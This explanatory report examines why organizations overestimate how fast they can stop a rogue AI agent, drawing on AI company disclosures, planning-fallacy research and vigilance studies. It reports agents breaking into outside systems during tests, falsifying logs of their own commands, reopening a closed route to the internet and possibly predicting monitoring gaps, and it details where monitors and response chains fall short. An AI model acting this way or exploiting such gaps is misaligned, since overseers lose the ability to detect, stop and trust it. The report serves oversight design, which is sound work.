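# Why organizations misjudge how fast their own AI oversight can act

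## How an AI system is stopped and where the time goes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and starting other agents. Companies run them in large numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's count of roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, and in 2026 agents belonging to several leading developers broke into computer systems outside the tests they were taking. An organization that runs agents therefore needs oversight, meaning the people, monitors and procedures for watching and stopping an AI system.

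A company that says it can shut an agent down in minutes needs more than a switch to make that true. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no red button exists, because a powerful AI system runs across many machines and turning off one server leaves the others running. DW reported that the "kill switch" in a bill before the US Congress in July 2026 would likewise mean disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Before anyone uses a control, a person or a system also has to find out that the agent needs stopping, which can take most of the time.

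### The response chain

The response chain is the series of steps between an AI system's first harmful act and a confirmed stop: detection, acknowledgement, diagnosis, decision, shutdown and verification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can exploit AI agents, gives a similar list that security teams already use: detect, triage, contain, eradicate and recover. "Triage" in that list combines several human steps that are worth separating because each can be slow for a different reason. Eradication and recovery happen after the stop, so they are not part of the chain.

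Monitors do most of the detection. A monitor is software, often a second AI model, that reads an agent's actions or its written reasoning and raises alerts. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by contrast, rarely watched their agents at work and relied mostly on checking the finished output. The researchers suspect this is because the developers handed over small, quick tasks.

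How soon a monitor can raise an alert depends on when it reads the agent's actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which the monitor reviews actions after the agent has carried them out, as the practice at frontier AI companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, public accounts suggest that such monitors read a whole conversation within about 30 minutes of its completion. Because those 30 minutes start only when the conversation ends, an agent that went wrong in the first minute of a six-hour session could do damage for nearly six hours before the monitor started reading. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since added detectors that run on every fragment of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

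An alert has no effect until someone picks it up. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. Less serious flags may wait in a queue, which software filters before people see it. In its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that a second filtering stage discards 95% of one monitor's flags, and that researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of individual agent runs) a week across the whole system. By August, Anthropic's monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 still reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues consider a sudden burst of 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to review at 50 a week. They acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether they could speed up enough.

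Whoever opens the alert then has to work out what the agent is doing by reading a long run of commands and output, perhaps from a task someone else set. They have to tell an attack from an odd-looking software installation, and the record can be misleading. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents falsified the log of some of their own commands during the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

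An engineer who understands the problem may still lack the authority to stop the system. Stopping it also interrupts useful work, as TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* acknowledges, so an engineer who is only fairly sure may look for a manager first. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it would write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Without such rules, staff have to settle those questions during the emergency.

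Shutting an agent down means revoking the passwords and keys it uses, cutting its network connections, and pausing or ending its processes. Many teams build the kill switch as a setting that running software checks at intervals. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineer's blog post, adds up the resulting delays. If the software checks once a minute, the stop can take a minute to arrive, and every further layer that keeps its own copy of the setting adds another wait. Nobody chose the total delay, which comes from defaults that were each sensible for ordinary uses.

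Finally, somebody has to check that the agent and any other agents it started have stopped, and that any access it gained has ended. Otherwise the stop may only appear to have worked. OpenAI, for example, rebuilt a compromised internal service in early July 2026, and by July 8 agents had found a new way through it to the internet.

The steps need not come in this order, and changing the order can matter more than speeding up any one of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built for its internal cybersecurity tests, which blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the shutdown comes before the diagnosis, a slow human response stalls the test instead of allowing a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI described a related monitor that can pause a session and let the user decide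 whether to continue.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI requires responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the agent may keep working while they investigate. The company's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. However, Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors that block automatically generally stop only a single action, after which the agent can try another route, and that stricter blocking would probably slow useful work.

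### Response time, time available and coverage

Response time is the time from the start of the harmful activity to a confirmed stop. Time available runs from the same start until the moment when stopping the activity no longer prevents the harm. Oversight succeeds only if

detection + acknowledgement + diagnosis + decision + shutdown + verification < time available.

The figures in the following example are invented.

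| Step | Minutes | Clock when the step ends |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity starts | | 14:00 |
| Detection | 5 | 14:05 |
| Acknowledgement | 5 | 14:10 |
| Diagnosis | 10 | 14:20 |
| Decision | 5 | 14:25 |
| Shutdown and verification | 5 | 14:30 |

The company in this example tells customers that it can stop an agent in five minutes. That figure is right for the last row, which its engineers have timed, but the full response takes 30 minutes. If the agent needs 20 minutes to copy a customer database to an outside server, the copy finishes just as the engineer on duty understands what the alert is about. A better switch would hardly help, because even an instant one would not stop the agent until 14:25.

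How much time an organization has to stop an AI system depends on the harm. Nobody can recall an email once an agent has sent it. Restoring a deleted file can wait until next week if there is a good backup, and a flaw hidden in training code may do nothing until someone trains a model with it. A 30-minute response can therefore be fast enough for one kind of damage and too slow for another, and a company that quotes a single speed for "stopping the AI" leaves out how much time each harm allows.

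Published response times often cover only part of the chain from concerning activity to shutdown. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, and responders then have up to 30 minutes to clear the flag or pause the work. Together, these targets allow an hour, which excludes the time before the system surfaces the activity and the time the shutdown itself takes. *AIR* (2026), a paper on automatic incident handling for agents, uses "response time" to mean only the time that containment and recovery actions take, and it separately times the check that an incident has occurred. That measure is reasonable inside an agent's own software, but a reader who took it for the whole chain would be badly misled. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure closer to the full time, in which companies add up the time from activity to flag, from flag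 to review, and from review to mitigation.

These timings apply only to activity that someone is watching. Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that monitoring sees and that staff can stop. An agent whose logs a company can read but whose processes it cannot halt is therefore outside coverage. The figure also depends on which activity is counted, because coverage can be high in one category of work and absent in another. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, yet its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

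Sampling lowers the figure further. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors read a quarter of the exchanges in which its most common agent tools took actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Most agent runs involve many exchanges, so the monitor has a good chance of reading at least one from a given run when it samples a quarter of them, but only a slim chance at 0.2%. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

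### Safety arguments and control arguments

Companies quote speeds to customers and also rely on them when they argue that a system is fit to run. A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power usually call it a safety case. One kind of safety argument tries to show that the AI has no tendency to do harm, but nobody yet knows how to establish this with confidence. Another kind, called a control argument, tries to show that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the AI tried to cause it.

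*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to make a control argument. The developer assumes that some AI systems and users will pursue their best strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome. A red team (people asked to attack or test an organization's defenses as a real adversary would) lists the strategies available to these systems and users, then designs stand-in tasks such that an AI that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer must then show that the AI fails these tasks even after being trained to succeed at them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any demonstration that design or configuration keeps a system from exceeding its authorized capabilities. Human response speed is a challenge under the narrower definition, which assumes that the AI is trying to do harm.

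According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the most straightforward control argument relies on a monitoring system that checks everything the AI outputs. If the system checks each output before it takes effect and holds back whatever it flags, the argument doesn't depend on how fast people respond. If the check happens afterwards, the argument also assumes that, for each harm it covers, people can complete the response chain in the time available. Because response times vary, this assumption is really about the probability that they finish in time. Anthropic is careful to present its offline monitoring as a significant layer of defense against threats from which it can recover, meaning those that leave a long time to respond.

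### Four errors about speed

An organization can overestimate its oversight in several ways, which need different remedies. It may list every step correctly but underestimate how long each one takes. If every step in the invented example took 50% longer than planned, the stop would come after 45 minutes instead of 30, even though nothing had happened that anyone would call a failure.

An organization may also leave steps out of its estimate. The company that advertises five minutes does this, as does one that starts timing at the alert, when the agent may already have been working for hours. Timing the last step more accurately doesn't correct for the missing steps.

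Overstated monitoring coverage is a different problem, because the response to an unmonitored act may never begin. If monitors read 80% of an organization's agent activity and harmful acts are spread evenly across all of it, one harmful act in five raises no alert and continues until someone happens to find it. An even spread is an optimistic assumption when an agent is trying to avoid notice. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, though it thinks its model is unlikely to exploit them competently.

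Finally, the right people may get the alert in time and decide not to stop the system. Anthropic found cases in which human reviewers dismissed automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those flags concerned training material, not an agent in the middle of an attack, but the process failed at the same step, and faster alerts would not have fixed it.

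All four errors require an organization to have some belief about its own oversight, but it may have none about speed. One engineer's impression, published on tianpan.co, is that nobody measures the time between the decision to stop a system and the actual stop. The companies' own documents suggest similar gaps. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behavior and find effective fixes. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. GovAI has had to recommend that companies publish the lag between an attack and its detection.

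Not knowing how fast you can stop an AI system is a different problem from overestimating your speed. An organization that admits it doesn't know can time a drill, and until then it has reason to be cautious about what it lets an agent access. One that believes it needs five minutes when it really needs 30 sees no reason for the drill, and may already have used the five-minute figure to decide how much access its agents get. Showing that an organization misjudged its speed requires an earlier estimate to compare with the measured time, because a slow response alone shows only that people were slow.

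## Predictions of one's own speed

Psychologists have compared people's predictions of their own speed with measured times since the 1970s. The studies covered students writing theses, volunteers doing office chores and software developers writing code, not people stopping AI agents. But they recorded both an estimate made before the work began and the time it actually took, which AI companies rarely publish for their own oversight.

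### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The term doesn't cover someone who guesses that a kitchen renovation will take two weeks without knowing how long renovations usually take.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tests Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, which distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the task itself, such as its steps and what might slow them down. Distributional information concerns how long similar tasks have taken. People who predict their own finishing time mostly use singular information. They imagine themselves working through the steps, usually without delays.

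Buehler and colleagues first studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honors thesis. An interviewer phoned them and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would hand it in, as well as the dates if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Share who finished by the forecast date |
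|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. The worst-case forecasts are the most instructive for emergency planning. When students imagined everything going wrong, they predicted close to the typical completion time, and about half of them finished even later than they had predicted. Students who predicted a longer wait did generally take longer (the correlation was 0.77). An organization could likewise know which of its systems would be slowest to stop and still be too optimistic about all of them.

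People often miss even the deadlines they are nearly certain they will meet. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Planning Fallacy* describes a later study in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. A safety argument that depends on people stopping an agent in time needs the same kind of near-certain estimate.

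A thesis is a large and unfamiliar job, so Buehler and colleagues also asked 104 students about school assignments and chores, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, the students predicted that the school tasks would take 5.8 days and the chores 5.0, but they took 10.7 and 9.2 days. The students were on average 74% sure they would finish the school task by the time they predicted, but only 37% did.

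Deadlines influenced the students more than their own predictions did. Of the 62 students whose school task had an outside deadline, 81% met the deadline, while only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. People responding to a harmful agent also have limited time, but nobody tells them in advance when it will run out, so they have no due date to hurry them.

### Why people expect to be faster than they are

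Kahneman and Tversky's account implies that people making a prediction think about their plan and not about past cases. Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for the work and how it would go, 3% concerned possible obstacles, and 7% concerned past experience. However, students who finished on time had been no more likely to mention the past than students who finished late. The recordings therefore show what people think about when they predict, but they don't establish that this causes the error.

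Buehler and colleagues tested the cause in their next experiment, in which 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group described how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this time if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible account of how that would happen.

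| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Share who finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Remembering past experience made little difference to students' predictions until they had to apply it to the task at hand. Buehler and colleagues think people explain away their earlier delays, and the students who finished late tended to blame something temporary and specific to that assignment. An organization can treat a slow incident the same way, for example by blaming the delay on the only engineer who understood the system being on a flight that day and assuming she will be available next time.

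Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie offered a different explanation in 2005. They argued that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were, so their forecasts are too short. Reminding people to consult their memories is enough if those memories are accurate, but people who misremember need to measure how long tasks take.

Experiments with origami favor the memory explanation. Students who had never folded a paper rabbit predicted that making three would take 20 minutes, but it took them 11. If optimism caused the errors, these students should have guessed too low, since they had no past experience to restrain them. Other students, who had just folded three, thought it had taken 10 minutes when it had taken 13.5. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008), people predicted more accurately in all three experiments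 when they were given measured durations to work from.

The tutorial experiment is evidence against faulty memory as the explanation. Its students recalled that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and forecasts based on that memory would have been far too pessimistic. Their memory therefore can't explain why they predicted finishing earlier than they did. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, also doubt that memory for durations is so poor. They cite earlier work by Burt and others in which people estimated the length of events in their own lives very accurately, and their estimates barely changed over ten years.

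Each explanation may be right about a different quantity. The tutorial experiment measured when students got around to a one-hour job, while the origami experiments measured how long the work itself took. In a reply to critics that McKenzie lists under 2005, the three researchers describe memory bias as coexisting with the planning fallacy. The time taken to respond to an AI incident includes both the wait before somebody picks up the alert and the work that person then has to do.

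People may also underestimate a job because they leave out steps. Kruger and Evans (2004) argued that people picture a job as a whole and overlook some of its parts, so listing the parts makes their forecast longer. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports the same effect in software work, where dividing a task into smaller ones raised the predicted total.

A longer total doesn't prove that anyone had forgotten a step, though. Forsyth and Burt had students estimate how long three short office tasks would take, either one by one or all together. For one set of tasks, the separate estimates added up to 8.9 minutes too long, while the combined estimate was only 1.5 minutes too long. All the students had the same written list of tasks, so none had hidden steps to discover. When the tasks lasted 20 to 40 minutes each, the separate estimates were fairly accurate and the combined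 ones too short. An organization that estimates "the response" as a single item is therefore likely to get a shorter total than one that estimates each step, even if everyone involved knows the steps.

Handoffs between people are easy to leave out of a time estimate because they aren't anybody's task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a Lego experiment in which total working time rose by as much as 50% when teams grew from two people to four. People tend to underestimate the time that coordination adds. A serious AI incident can involve an engineer on duty, a security team, a manager with the authority to stop the system and whoever gave the agent its task, and each of them has to be told what is going on.

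All these explanations assume that people believe their forecasts. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, has argued that promoters often understate cost and time on purpose, because an honest figure would lose them the approval or the contract. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite his finding with Allison Stewart that the Summer Olympics had overrun their predicted costs by an average of 252%, and that no Games had cost less than predicted. That record is consistent with deliberate understatement, but also with sincere optimism, which would produce errors in the same direction.

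Deceit can't be the whole explanation, because students gain nothing by misleading an interviewer about their thesis. Buehler and colleagues also told half of the students in their one-week study that the researchers would check how accurate their predictions were, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Incentives do matter somewhat. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the error, while paying them for fast completion increases it. A company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to quote a short response time and, unless customers ask for test results, little reason to quote an accurate one.

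Even honest and unbiased estimates can mislead an organization that uses them to decide what to allow. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people are more likely to start a project when they have underestimated the work, so the projects that go ahead overrun more often than the unstarted ones would have. Suppose ten teams would each need 30 minutes to stop their agent, and their estimates range from 15 to 45 minutes, with an average of 30. If the company grants wide access only to teams that estimate 25 minutes or less, every team it approves has underestimated.

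The error in a prediction also depends on who makes it. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish the tutorial tended to overestimate the time needed. Groups tend to underestimate it. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, reports on two studies in which Buehler's team followed hundreds of business students through long group projects and found that their group estimates were more optimistic than their individual ones. An estimate that the response team agrees on in a meeting is therefore a poor substitute for one from a colleague outside the team.

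### Tasks that last minutes

Most of this evidence might have little bearing on AI oversight, because a thesis takes weeks and people may need to stop an agent in minutes. People often overestimate how long very short tasks will take. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie had collected 35 comparisons of predicted and actual time to support the claim that people generally underestimate, and Forsyth and Burt later sorted these comparisons by how long the tasks took.

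| Actual length of the task | Comparisons in which people underestimated |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 10 of 18 |
| 2.4 to 16.8 hours | 3 of 4 |
| 1 to 55.5 days | 11 of 13 |

For tasks under an hour, people are about as likely to overestimate the time they need as to underestimate it. In Forsyth and Burt's first experiment, 40 students predicted how long they would need for six office tasks, such as delivering letters to pigeonholes, that each took roughly three to eight minutes. When students estimated the tasks separately, the average prediction was too long for every task.

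Forsyth and Burt attribute much of this to rounding. Nearly three-quarters of the predictions were round figures, and half were exactly five or ten minutes. Someone who rounds a three-minute errand up to five minutes overestimates it, as did everybody who estimated the letter delivery by itself. Rounding a seven-minute job down to five minutes underestimates it, and most students did not allow too much time for adding up a sheet of bills, which took about seven minutes. Companies also quote response times in round figures, so some of the error in a claim of "five minutes" or "half an hour" may come from rounding rather than optimism.

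Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found a much earlier turning point. For tasks lasting between one and 15 minutes, their participants overestimated the duration of those under about two minutes and underestimated the longer ones. Participants in another laboratory had overestimated the duration of three-minute errands.

There may be no fixed duration at which people switch from overestimating to underestimating. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to hold down a key for the same length of time. For an interval of 847 milliseconds, they held the key too briefly when that interval was the longest in the set, and too long a week later when it was the shortest. People pull their judgments toward the middle of the range they have in mind. An engineer used to half-day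 outages may overestimate how long a ten-minute shutdown will take, while one who normally restarts servers in seconds may underestimate it.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's wider 2012 review of the research found no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate time. The typical error was 20% to 30%. Estimates for small software tasks were not optimistic, and the familiar pattern of underestimation appeared only when they restricted the data to projects of at least 100 working hours, where the median overrun was about 20%. That overrun, among professionals, is much smaller than the thesis study would suggest.

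The relation between task length and error is hard to measure. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports the reverse pattern in software data, with short tasks tending to run over and long ones tending to finish early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen offer a possible reason for such conflicting results. If researchers sort tasks by actual time, tasks delayed by bad luck tend to be counted as long, which makes long tasks look underestimated. Sorting by predicted time has the opposite effect, because tasks with overly cautious forecasts tend to be counted as long. In their comparison, all seven studies that sorted by actual time or cost found that larger tasks overran more, while those that sorted by the prediction found little or no underestimation of large tasks.

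Forsyth and Burt's table sorts by actual time, so it may exaggerate the trend. Experiments in which the researcher sets the size of the task avoid this problem. In one, participants predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper, and they were more optimistic about the larger stacks. The trend is therefore real, at least for small tasks, but it does not establish the number of minutes at which optimism begins.

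The objection rules out applying the thesis results directly to shutdowns. The Waterloo students took 55.5/33.9 times as long as they predicted, but that ratio can't be used to correct an engineer's ten-minute estimate. For a single familiar action, such as revoking a password, this research suggests the estimate will probably be about right or a little long.

A whole incident response is less like the laboratory tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that experimenters choose short jobs with few unexpected obstacles, which are a major reason why people underestimate. An incident consists largely of such obstacles. The alert may be unclear, the logs may be incomplete and the person with the right permissions may be asleep. Underestimates can also be much larger than overestimates, because a response expected to take ten minutes can run an hour over but can't finish an hour early. A company's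 engineers may therefore overestimate how long each switch takes while the company underestimates how long it needs to stop an agent.

The way someone asks for an estimate can make it too optimistic, even for a short task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that students expected to read four pages of a book in five minutes but only ten pages in 30 minutes, so the shorter limit more than doubled their predicted speed. "Could you stop the AI within five minutes?" also sets a short limit, so it is safer to ask "How long would it take you to stop the AI?"

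A number in the question or the background can also have a large effect on an estimate. In another of their experiments, software professionals estimated how many hours a job would take. Some first heard how many hours the customer expected and were told to disregard that figure. The median estimate was 160 hours among those who heard no figure, 300 among those who heard 800, 100 among those who heard 40, and 60 among those who heard the absurd figure of four. OpenAI's 30-minute targets may be sensible goals, but anyone at the company will also have them in mind when estimating how long a real response would take.

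### Forecasting from past cases

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to begin with the record. The forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, finds out how long they took, and only then considers what is special about the new one. They also proposed a rule for combining the record with a person's own judgment:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

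Here r measures, from 0 to 1, how closely such intuitive estimates track what happens. If past shutdowns took 40 minutes on average, an engineer guesses 15, and r is 0.4, the forecast is 40 + 0.4 × (15 − 40) = 30 minutes. As r rises from 0 to 1, the forecast moves from the past average to the engineer's guess.

When everybody's guesses are too short, the rule carries part of that error into the forecast. The thesis students' predictions correlated at 0.77 with the actual times and were 21.6 days too short on average. Using 0.77 for r would still leave the average forecast more than 16 days too short. A forecaster who has kept the engineer's earlier guesses can avoid this by comparing the new guess with the average of those guesses instead of with the average duration.

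Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* advises asking how long similar projects took, ignoring everything special about the current one, and accepting the answer even though it will sound absurdly long. There is good evidence that using past cases reduces optimism, but it may not make individual forecasts more accurate. In the tutorial experiment, students who had to apply their past experience no longer erred toward optimism, since their forecasts were too late as often as too early. Yet those forecasts missed by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 days for students with no reminder.

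People predict durations more accurately from measured times than from remembered ones. In three experiments by Roy and colleagues, records of actual durations made predictions more accurate, even when the records came from other people. A company that has never had to stop a rogue agent could therefore use timings from one that has. Without records, practice may not help much. Shape of Code reports that software developers' estimates do not become more accurate with experience, and that only 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of two of the actual time.

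Choosing the reference class is hard because few organizations have ever had to stop a harmful agent. They must decide whether ordinary security incidents, false alarms or shutdown drills are similar enough to count. A team that wants a low estimate can easily find a reason to exclude the slowest case, much as the late students explained away their past delays. Deciding which kinds of cases to include before looking at the response times helps prevent this.

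Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's account of judgments pulled toward the middle implies that a forecast near the class average will also be too short for unusually slow incidents. They consider this acceptable because such forecasts are closer on average. That tradeoff doesn't work for a safety argument, which needs the whole spread of past times because the slow incidents are the ones in which the harm gets through.

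### What professionals say about halting an AI system

The largest set of estimates about AI in particular comes from a survey by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance. It asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. In Europe, 59% did not know and 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

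Respondents who answered "don't know" were admitting uncertainty, so these figures don't prove overconfidence. Their answers also may not reflect what their organizations know, because ISACA surveyed individuals. A privacy specialist or an auditor may have no idea how long a shutdown takes, while an operations engineer at the same organization could answer at once.

The 32% who gave a time may be right, but ISACA did not compare any answer with a measured shutdown, so its survey doesn't show which companies are well prepared and which are only hopeful. The question is also ambiguous, because "halt" could mean the whole response chain or only the shutdown step, and "an AI system" could be anything from a chatbot on a website to thousands of agents with access to the company's code. Two people who both answered "within 60 minutes" may have had very different events in mind.

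The importance of a fast shutdown depends on how people otherwise supervise the system. In the same survey, 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, which makes a slow shutdown less dangerous. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when something alerts them to a possible problem. Organizations in these last two groups rely much more on a fast shutdown for protection. One in five respondents did not know how people oversee AI decisions.

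According to ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organization has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) adds that 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. Even if the entire 12% were among the 32% who believed they could halt a system within an hour, that would leave 20 percentage points. So at least five in eight of the people who gave that estimate did not report a documented shutdown process that their organization regularly tests.

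## How quickly people respond when they watch automated systems

People who estimate how fast a company can stop an AI agent usually assume that someone is paying attention when something goes wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search effectively for submarines. Later experiments studied radiologists, drivers of partly automated cars and, most recently, people who approve AI agents' actions.

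### Watching for something rare

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the radar problem with a clock that had no numbers. Its pointer moved in small, regular steps but occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and volunteers had to press a key whenever it did. In a two-hour session, they missed a larger share of the jumps after the first half hour than during it.

An engineer who watches an agent's commands scroll past has much the same task as Mackworth's volunteers. Someone reviewing a finished transcript can instead take as long as necessary, like a radiologist reading a medical scan. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas the signals in experiments like Mackworth's are brief.

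Even with unlimited time, people miss things that rarely turn up. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested this with specialists who read mammograms. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when the researchers made cancer common. The scans were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a larger difference among players of a baggage-screening game, who spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize.

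Mind wandering seems to cause many of these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. On a quarter of the searches, participants then reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed the rare T more often than the common one, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. It also made people slower to report that a display contained no T, so a reviewer who spends a long time on a transcript may not be reading it carefully.

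Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Adding test targets did help. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays containing a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told people after each extra display whether they had found it, people also found more of the rare real targets. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A company could plant known attacks among the transcripts its staff review. But the benefit in the study depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones, so staff who practiced on stolen passwords might be no better at noticing sabotaged training code.

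### False alarms

Monitoring software spares people most of this searching, but when harmful acts are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake.

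Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks the company's coding agent's actions before they run. A fast first stage flags 93.4% of dangerous actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage rechecks the flagged actions, after which only 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones remain flagged. The table applies these rates to a million actions, using an invented figure of 1 in 10,000 for the share that are dangerous.

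| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 999,900 | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Alerts that are real | about 1 in 910 | about 1 in 49 |

The full system clears 99.6% of harmless actions, yet 98% of its alerts are false. Anthropic measured the detection rates on only 52 real cases, but those rates barely affect the share of false alerts. If the monitor caught all 100 dangerous actions and raised the same number of false alerts, 98% of its alerts would still be false.

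If a person needed five minutes to check each alert, the 4,083 alerts would take 340 hours, or about four hours for every real danger. A real alert may wait behind dozens of false ones. Someone who has just closed 48 false alerts also has good reason to expect that the next one is false, and may finish another job before opening it or accept the first innocent explanation that comes to mind. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) similarly warns that drivers may mistake an early request to take control of an automated car for a false alarm and not respond.

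Anthropic's coding tool avoids much of this review work because its classifier blocks a flagged action instead of sending every flag to a person. The agent usually finds another way to do the job, so after a false alarm it just has to try again. The tool brings in the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. An offline monitor can't block actions this way because it reads them after they have happened.

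### Drivers taking back control

Cars that drive themselves part of the time rely on a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages under particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

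Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which shows what makes people faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
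| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

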